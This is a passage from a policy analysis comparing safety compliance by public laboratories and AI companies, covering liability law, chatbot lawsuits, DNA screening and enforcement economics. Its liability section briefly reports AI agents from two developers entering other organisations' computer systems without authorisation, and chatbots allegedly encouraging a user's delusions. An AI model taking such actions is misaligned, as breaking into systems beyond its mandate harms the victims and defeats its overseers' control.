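Apertus was trained with about one sixteenth of the 10^26 operations at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. It therefore can't show whether a public laboratory would keep a promise to pause, because it wasn't near the level of danger at which companies promise to do so.

### Academic and commercial AI agents

AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documents 67 agents that were available at the end of 2024, 18 from academic projects and 49 from companies. The researchers used public information and asked every developer for corrections, but only 36% replied.

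Academic developers had released the code for 16 of their 18 agents (89%), compared with 17 of 49 (35%) for companies. The reasons for the academics' openness are probably much the same as for Apertus.

Safety information was rare. Developers had published a safety policy for 13 of the 67 agents, the results of their own safety tests for five, and the results of outside tests for six. Casper and colleagues don't separate these figures for universities and companies, but they report that most of the agents with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if companies had published all 13 safety policies, 36 of their 49 agents (73%) would have had none, so a university that published nothing would have done little worse than the typical company.

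Academic developers did better on openness, while a few large companies did better on publishing safety tests, so which group complied better depends on what the standard requires. Open code lets outsiders run their own tests but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Academic agents were also usually simpler, and a university may reasonably do less testing on a research prototype than a company does on a product with millions of users. Most of these developers had not promised to publish safety tests, so not publishing them isn't necessarily a breach.

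The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), is less useful for this comparison because it selected agents partly by search volume and the developer's market value, which favours well-funded companies. However, it separates agents for which the researchers found no safety information from those whose developers confirmed that there was none. Many studies of AI pledges do not make this distinction.

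### Buying DNA from suppliers that screen

Universities may publish few safety tests partly because their funders seldom ask for them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of 407 AI-related funding opportunities from the US government, of which nine (2%) contained explicit AI guardrails. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) points out that officials must decide what counts as AI before they can attach conditions to it, and that a 2022 law on AI training for federal staff does not explicitly cover grant specialists.

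American AI policy produced one clear funding-linked mandate, which concerns synthetic DNA. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which screen orders by checking both the requested sequence and the customer to avoid helping someone make a biological weapon. The US government first recommended screening as a voluntary practice in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and the industry adopted its own standards.

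President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI turned the recommendation into a condition of funding. The concern was that AI might make it easier to misuse biology, and screening could stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical product. Under the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published in April 2024, researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The condition also covered machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The order did not regulate suppliers directly.

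This rule is unusually easy for a university to follow. Researchers need to change nothing if their supplier already screens orders, and can switch suppliers if it doesn't. The supplier does most of what compliance requires, and it does so to sell to federally funded customers rather than to avoid a fine. The government also expected other research funders to adopt the rule. A supplier that has set up screening for its federally funded customers may well screen everyone's orders, so the rule could protect the public even when the customer is a company with no grants.

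The condition's future became uncertain soon after it took effect on 26 April 2025. From that date, suppliers had to take six steps before serving federally funded customers, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on biological research that required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August. The order also restricted grants for some dangerous experiments.

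The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen, and for the government to enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' own statements. This would have raised p.

But the White House missed its own deadline for the new framework, as the agencies in the study by Lawrence and colleagues often did. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, still says on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that it will provide an update when one is available. Legis1 reports that as of July 2026, nearly a year after the deadline, the government had neither revised nor replaced the 2024 version. Laboratories and suppliers have therefore had to plan around a rule that the government has said it will change.

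There is little evidence on how well laboratories complied in the meantime. Even a high rate would be hard to attribute to the condition, because many suppliers already screened. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that the government should require what responsible companies do voluntarily. The condition matters most for suppliers that would not otherwise have screened, so a full assessment would need to include how many of them changed their practice or lost customers.

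A company that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, just as its predecessors could ignore the gene-splicing rules of 1976. Trump's order of May 2025 asked for legislative proposals to close this gap. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to write the funding condition into law and extend screening beyond federally funded work. In June 2026, an open letter from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), similarly asked for a law that makes screening mandatory regardless of who pays for the research.

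## Liability: lawsuits, insurance and legal protection for compliant firms

A company that takes no public money has no grant to lose, but the people its work harms can sue it. Its liability exposure, D in the earlier inequality, is the damages it can expect to pay if they do. If fear of lawsuits explains why companies follow safety standards better than public laboratories do, companies should face larger claims, and larger claims should make organisations more careful. American law mostly does expose companies to larger claims, but the evidence that larger claims make organisations more careful is much weaker.

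### Negligence and strict liability

Most injury claims in the United States allege negligence, meaning that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), California makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of carelessness in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this test, reasonable care includes any precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance that the precaution prevents it. In the example from the first section, a $200,000 precaution prevented a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 million accident, or $500,000 of expected harm, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent.

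Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people take care. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

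The liability rule changes what a firm gains from a precaution. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 0.15% to 0.05%. Under strict liability, the firm's expected liability falls by 0.1% of $500 million, or $500,000 a year. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so it saves the full 0.15%, or $750,000 a year. Negligence therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to take this precaution, provided a court can tell whether it did. But a jury would struggle to judge a developer's thousands of decisions about training and testing. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to get those right too, and to delay a release if the model is dangerous even with every known precaution.

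### Harms too large to pay for

The economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a risk better in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage when a firm knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because the threat of damages leaves the firm to choose its own precautions. They also tend to cost less to administer, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must also check firms that never harm anyone. Regulation has the advantage when a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

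AI developers fit both descriptions. They know far more about their models than any government does, but the worst harms could cost more than the developers own, and many smaller harms are hard to trace. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

A firm that can't pay the full damages for a harm is judgment-proof. The most it can lose is what it has, so its expected damages are

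q × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)

The firm in the first section could pay $500 million. Suppose instead that it is worth $100 million and faces the same 0.1% chance of causing the same accident. Its expected loss is

0.001 × $100,000,000 = $100,000

That is half the cost of the precaution, so the firm does not comply, although the expected harm to other people is $500,000. The result would be the same if the accident did $500 billion of damage, since the firm cannot lose more than its assets. It would need assets of at least $200 million for the threat of damages to justify the precaution.

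A firm that can pay the whole $500 million may be under-deterred too, if its victims are unlikely to win in court. If it puts their chance of winning below 40%, it will skip the precaution, because its expected damages are then less than the precaution's $200,000 cost.

The largest AI developers could pay the damages from ordinary accidents. Anthropic's revenue of nearly $20 billion a year would cover a $500 million judgment many times over, but it would not cover the damages from a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. Small developers become judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards, at much lower amounts. A large company's subsidiary may too, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts.

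Shavell (1984) showed in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally works best. A regulator can set a minimum standard that binds every firm, however poor. The threat of damages can then push firms with money and inside knowledge to exceed it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe that nobody could compensate. When a developer causes a smaller harm that came close to being a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

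In a simplified form, the extra damages would be

(chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) / chance of a near miss

Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 million. The release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $20 million of damage. Under ordinary rules, the developer expects to pay 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, and ignores the disaster. Under Weil's rule, the developer would owe another $100 million ($1 million divided by 1%) if the near miss happened, so its expected payment rises to $1.2 million. This gives it a reason to reduce both risks before anything happens.

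The most serious objection is that the developer would try to prevent the near misses and not the catastrophe. It might find a cheap filter that stops the embarrassing accident but does nothing about the underlying danger. Its expected payment would then fall to zero, and the public would lose the warning that near misses provide. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen, but replies that courts should set the highest punitive damages for harms that a developer could not easily prevent without also reducing the catastrophic risk. This is sensible in theory, but it requires a court to know which safety measures would work against a disaster that has never happened.

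The court would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a thousand, and so would the damages. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in 10 billion, the extra damages would be $100,000 instead of $100 million. American courts would probably also resist the idea. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that an award more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. Weil's proposal also does nothing if the catastrophe happens without a near miss first, or if the punitive damages bankrupt a small developer.

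Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. He is right that a regulator would struggle to write good rules for a technology that companies understand better. But his argument is strongest for harms that a developer could pay for, and the case for regulating frontier AI rests largely on harms that a developer couldn't pay for.

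### How a promise can become a legal duty

Breaking a voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty in itself, but it can count against a company in a lawsuit. In a negligence case, the court has to decide what reasonable care required, and it may treat an industry standard as evidence. Someone suing a frontier developer that had no safety framework could point to the 12 companies that had published one. Following the standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the tugboats' owners responsible for not having working radios, even though carrying them wasn't a general custom. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

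A regulator can also treat a broken public promise as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long done this to companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach, but it can obtain an order, and violating the order can be expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

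It is less clear that this would work for a safety framework. The FTC has to show that a misleading statement would matter to consumers, and someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether its developer tests for biological weapons risks. Investors or business customers might have a better claim that they relied on the promise.

The privacy cases suggest that companies facing liability for broken promises will make vaguer promises, rather than none at all, as critics usually argue. Companies still publish privacy policies, but they have lawyers write them. California's SB 53 gives AI developers a similar reason to be vague. The critics' worry is justified for deception claims, because a company that makes no promise can't break one. It matters less for negligence claims, because a developer that publishes nothing must still take reasonable care, and a court can compare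 it with more open developers. Following a detailed safety framework may even be a developer's best defence against a negligence claim.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known AI injury cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology. The claims in this and related cases included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

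In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for the purpose of claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling meant that other developers might have to defend a chatbot's design before a jury.

The parties agreed to settle before a jury heard the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it in January 2026, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. They did not admit liability in the court filings or immediately disclose the terms. This limits the deterrent effect on other developers, who can't tell from an undisclosed settlement how much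 a similar death would cost them.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. They claimed that OpenAI designed a defective product and failed to warn them of known dangers, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Raine had misused the product and broken its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide.

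Both companies changed their products, and other institutions were putting pressure on them at the same time.

| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lawsuit | Added a pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline in 2024 | Already directed users to crisis hotlines |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| After the lawsuit | Separate model for teenagers (December 2024); ban on open-ended chats for under-18s (announced October 2025) | Parental controls (September 2025); no discussion of suicide with under-18s |
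| Other pressure | FTC inquiry (September 2025); California chatbot law (October 2025) | The same inquiry and law |

Thubron presents OpenAI's changes as a result of the lawsuit, and the timing makes this plausible, but the death itself, the publicity or the FTC's inquiry could also have prompted them. Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued, but only about seven weeks after the FTC's inquiry began and about two weeks after California's governor signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The company had introduced its hotline pop-up before Garcia sued, so the lawsuit itself can't have prompted that change. The company may have expected a lawsuit, which would count as an effect of liability, but outsiders can't establish that from the dates alone.

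A better test would compare developers that families sued with similar developers that they didn't. Even that would be difficult, because developers that weren't sued could also react to the lawsuits. Internal documents might answer the question by showing what managers discussed when they approved each change, but such documents tend to stay private when a case settles before trial.

The changes may not have lasted or worked either. Thubron adds that OpenAI relaxed some mental health restrictions about a month after introducing them. In October 2026 the family of a 15-year-old sued OpenAI over his death that April. They allege that ChatGPT alerted neither his parents nor the authorities after he asked it about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, the safeguards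 that OpenAI introduced after the Raine lawsuit failed in this case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced two other new lawsuits against OpenAI on the same day.

Courts have so far ruled mostly on whether such cases may continue. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to stop a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted the case dismissed because a separate lawsuit over the same deaths was already under way in state court. The judge ruled on that overlap and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

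### AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

The 2026 incidents could lead to a different kind of claim, because the victims were organisations rather than users. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. The best-known consequences so far have been investigations rather than damages claims.

An organisation that sued for negligence could cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its tests were badly configured, which sounds like a lack of ordinary care. But many American courts don't allow negligence claims for financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, unless someone was injured or property was damaged. The federal law against hacking also lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and it is uncertain whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks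 in without being told to.

In October 2025 the Governor of California (2025) announced a new law to stop defendants from escaping liability by claiming that an AI acted autonomously. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. This matters a good deal for agents, since developers could otherwise be expected to argue that the agent acted on its own. A developer can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, but that will be less convincing after the summer of 2026, when both companies publicly described what their agents had done.

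### Insurance and its exclusions

Liability insurers have started to exclude claims related to AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies other than general liability, excluding claims that arise from almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional or specific to one insurer, so AI companies may still be able to get cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure, but its sources agreed that the cover was far less than multibillion-dollar claims could require.

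An insurance exclusion can make a rich company more careful, since it will have to pay the damages itself. For a judgment-proof company, the exclusion mainly means that victims go unpaid. An exclusion also removes the insurer's financial reason to check a company's precautions.

Compulsory insurance could solve much of the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law required the $100 million firm to buy $500 million of cover before starting work. If the firm skipped the precaution, the insurer would expect to pay an extra $500,000 a year and would raise the premium by at least that much. The firm would therefore spend $200,000 on the precaution to avoid the higher premium. It would not buy this much cover voluntarily, because most of the cover would protect other people's money.

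This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution. Otherwise the insurer has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and carelessness costs a firm less than it would without insurance. Insurers also have almost no history of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium. Weil's more recent framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it when announcing a talk by him, includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. The framework keeps punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

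### Legal protection in California and Illinois

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal claims or penalties if it meets a stated standard. It gives firms a reason to adopt a voluntary standard and makes their legal costs more predictable. Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, has promoted the idea in several states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began as a safe harbour for developers of certified AI models. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury could have used the certificate as a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity reduces a firm's incentive to take care and leaves injured people to bear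 the cost. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. Trial lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill.

The protection disappeared over the next year. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), from January, lists no such defence among the bill's provisions, although its estimate of court costs still mentions a legal presumption. By July the bill was about a state commission that would set voluntary standards for AI auditors, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

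The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, contains no safe harbour. A state agency must set out by 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore use the audit as evidence of care, but the injured person can still argue that the developer was careless. An auditor may charge the developer, who gets no guarantee in return, so the law gives developers much less reason to volunteer than the original bill did. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

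A full safe harbour leaves a firm with no financial reason to take precautions beyond those the standard requires. If a certificate costs $100,000 and removes $500,000 of expected damages, the firm will buy it. Another precaution, which the certificate doesn't require, might cost $200,000 and prevent $400,000 of expected harm. The firm would take this precaution without the safe harbour, but not once it holds the certificate. The public's protection then depends entirely on how good the standard is. A safe harbour also appeals least to judgment-proof firms, the ones that worry Shavell most, because they already have little to lose in court.

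Illinois considered a much weaker bargain in SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These were harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and produce a transparency report, or agree to follow the EU's safety requirements (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Munis reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

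This would have protected developers from the claims that are already hardest to enforce. A careless developer could have faced ordinary negligence claims if its model had injured 99 people, but would have been immune if the model had injured 100. Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". The law professor Anat Lior pointed out that courts don't usually ask about a defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous.

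OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour and had backed the bill for other reasons. The Senate sent the bill back to a committee on 22 May. Both companies endorsed a rival bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence that reputation can limit what a company asks for, though the safe harbour already looked unlikely to pass by then.

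### European product liability from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is making AI companies easier to sue. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. The harm can include medically recognised psychological damage, which could matter in cases about chatbots.

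The directive also helps claimants who don't know how the product works. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A company that breaks such a rule could therefore owe damages as well as a fine. Courts will have to decide which duties in the AI Act count as such rules. Breaking a voluntary pledge doesn't trigger the presumption, but a claimant could still use the breach to argue that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

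Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an organisation in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A university that gives a model away may therefore be exempt, while a company that builds the same model into a product it sells can be liable for the model's defects.

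### Why public laboratories face weaker claims

Under sovereign immunity, a government can't be sued without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim compensation for negligence by federal employees. A judge hears these cases without a jury. The Act does not allow punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't allow strict liability either. Neither of Weil's main proposals would therefore apply to a federal laboratory unless Congress changed the Act.

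A central Treasury fund pays most judgments against the government, so a careless government laboratory may keep its whole budget. Its scientists are protected too, because a claim against the government generally replaces any negligence claim against them.

The Act also excludes claims about discretionary decisions, such as how strictly to supervise a risky project. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), however, the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required. Employees have no discretion to break a specific mandatory rule, so the exclusion did not apply. A clear legal mandate can therefore expose a federal laboratory to lawsuits that a vague or voluntary standard would not. The difference is smaller for a company, since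 a court can hold it negligent under either kind of standard.

A state university's liability depends on state law. Texas allows only certain kinds of injury claims against its public universities and caps damages for deaths and injuries at $500,000 per incident. Massachusetts limits most claims against charities, including private universities, to $20,000 when the harm arises from their charitable work. The table applies the 0.1% risk from the earlier example to organisations with different legal protection, assuming that the victims suffer $500 million of bodily harm and win every claim the law allows.

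| Organisation | Most it could owe | Expected damages from skipping the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | $500 million | $500,000 |
| Company worth $100 million | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Texas public university | $500,000 | $500 |
| Nuclear laboratory contractor with federal indemnity | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the first organisation would take the $200,000 precaution to avoid damages. The university's expected damages are a thousandth of the rich company's, for reasons unrelated to how careful its scientists are. Dworkin's talk at Asilomar alarmed some academics who probably had less to fear than they thought.

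But some publicly funded laboratories lack this protection. People can sue the University of California for its employees' negligence, and California sets no general cap on the damages. Stanford, a private university in the same state, has a large endowment to protect. If liability were the main reason companies and universities differ, Californian universities should follow safety rules noticeably better than those in Texas or Massachusetts. The studies of gene-splicing committees and clinical trials did not make that comparison.

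### The evidence from medicine

Researchers have studied the effect of liability much more closely in medicine than in laboratory safety or AI. American doctors face frequent lawsuits, and states have changed their liability rules at different times, so researchers can compare patients' outcomes when the threat of a lawsuit is stronger or weaker.

Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of liability risk and the quality of medical care in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that examined deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of avoidable hospital stays and readmissions found a link. Of the 16 studies of childbirth, where lawsuits can be very large, nine found no link. Most of the evidence suggests that a greater threat of lawsuits does not improve care.

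This is a serious problem for the claim that companies comply because they fear lawsuits, but liability might work less well on doctors than on companies. Insurance pays nearly all malpractice damages, and a doctor's premium often depends more on speciality and location than on their own record. Injured patients also rarely sue. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 estimated that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. At that rate, even if every claim won full damages, a negligent injury that did $1 million of harm would lead to an average of only $15,000 in damages.

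Most of the studies also compare one level of liability with another, such as before and after a state capped damages, so they provide less evidence about what would happen if nobody could sue at all. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber came closer to testing this in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), using the American military's health system. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families could. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors responded to the threat of lawsuits, apparently by ordering extra treatment that did little good.

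Liability should be more effective for large AI developers than for doctors, because developers make decisions centrally, may have to pay much of a large judgment themselves, and can affect millions of users with one design change. A chatbot also leaves a written record of its conversation with the victim, which makes at least some harms easier to trace than a surgeon's mistake. But a developer could respond as the military doctors apparently did, with precautions that look good in court. Warnings and terms of service cost very little, and OpenAI has already relied on its terms of service in its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit.

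## Monitoring, credible penalties and resources: when a funding condition works poorly

Some public universities would owe very little if sued over an accident, but they may receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year in federal grants. A funder that makes those grants conditional on a safety standard can therefore threaten them with a much larger loss than any injured person can. NIH could withhold grants from universities that failed to post their trial results, but more than half of the grantees in the inspector general's audit still posted nothing.

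### A $50 million threat

Suppose a university has $50 million of grants that depend on following a safety standard, and that one of the required precautions costs $200,000 a year. If the university skips it, the funder has a 2% chance of finding out. Even then, there is only a 5% chance that the funder will withdraw the money. The expected loss is

0.02 × 0.05 × $50,000,000 = $50,000

The university saves $150,000 a year on average by breaking the rule. Threatening to withdraw more money is a poor solution, because the grants at stake would have to reach $200 million before the precaution made financial sense for the university, and a funder would be even less willing to withdraw that much. The table shows the effects of some other changes.

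| Change | Expected loss from a breach | University's cost of complying | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Funder finds 10% of breaches | $250,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Penalty of $1 million, imposed on 90% of the breaches found | $18,000 | $200,000 | No |
| The same penalty, with 25% of breaches found | $225,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Funder pays $160,000 towards the precaution | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

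The funder can get compliance most cheaply here by inspecting more universities. If an inspection costs $20,000 and always uncovers any breach, inspecting eight more universities in every hundred raises the chance of detecting a breach from 2% to 10%. This costs an average of $1,600 per university, compared with $160,000 for subsidising the precaution.

Reducing penalties without increasing inspections weakens compliance, because 98% of breaches still go unnoticed and the few that the funder finds now cost the university less. Smaller penalties become useful once the funder inspects more. A funder that found a quarter of all breaches could hardly freeze $50 million at one university after another, so it would probably leave nearly all of those breaches unpunished, but it could impose a $1 million penalty for each one.

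Subsidies are expensive, but inspections don't help a university that can't find $200,000. The calculation also assumes that administrators treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million as a cost of $50,000. Some would pay much more to avoid that loss, while others have never heard of a university losing its grants and may treat the chance as zero.

### Public and private facilities under the same law

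Environmental law allows a much larger comparison of public and private organisations than any laboratory study. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) examined American facilities that had to meet the same federal standards whoever owned them. Their data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

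Konisky and Teodoro chose these facilities because a public hospital does much the same work as a private one. They adjusted for past violations and penalties, the state, the year, and the surrounding county's income, unemployment and ethnic make-up. They also adjusted for differences between facilities, such as whether a plant was a major source of pollution or where a utility got its water.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
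|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | About 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | About 14% more |
| Monitoring and reporting violations by water utilities | About 29% more |
| Fine for a facility in breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% less likely |

The differences in air pollution breaches are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were in breach in an average year, and public ownership raised the likelihood of a breach by about one percentage point. Regulators were also less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the federal air pollution data, public facilities still did worse, but not by enough to rule out chance.

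The largest gap was in monitoring and reporting, which depends on staff taking samples on schedule and sending in the results. A utility may breach a health limit because its river is dirty, but a dirty river doesn't prevent it from filing a report. Universities likewise did worse than companies at posting trial results on time.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility needs elected officials to approve a higher price or a bigger budget. Public bodies can also appeal to political allies when a regulator takes action against them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it tried to finish the Tellico Dam in violation of the Endangered Species Act, and then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam.

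This explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The study contains no direct measure of a facility's budget, safety staff or exposure to lawsuits, any of which might account for the gap. Public hospitals may also take on harder work that private ones can refuse. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results broadly agree with theirs once they account for differences in method.

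In an older estimate, Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act. But local governments run most American sewage works, so public bodies could account for a large share of the breaches even if they complied as well as private facilities. Davies and Probst also say that public bodies were more likely than private ones to be in violation, which is a more useful comparison.

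### What happens between inspections

A university's biosafety committee usually checks a project at approval and again at a periodic review. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, describe the time in between as the least structured part of the system. Scientists repeat an experiment on a larger scale, replace equipment or hand the work to a new student. Many institutions have little means of checking whether the work still matches what the committee approved, and a funder in Washington knows even less. The paper draws on a national survey, interviews and a March 2026 meeting of biosafety professionals, so it reports the views of people who run these programmes and doesn't count breaches.

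The threat of losing money can make breaches harder to find. Gillum and Vogel argue that institutions worry about public scrutiny and their funding, so researchers may keep problems to themselves or consult the safety office late. In the grant example, if the threat of losing $50 million made people stop reporting mistakes, the chance of discovery might fall from 2% to 1%, which would halve the expected loss.

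One response is to let organisations police themselves and to reduce penalties for those that find, report and correct their own violations, as the US Environmental Protection Agency has done with companies since the 1990s. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which of the industrial facilities that committed to police themselves later improved. Their sample covered facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

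Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a company can expect inspectors to notice what it does without feeling that it signed under duress. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

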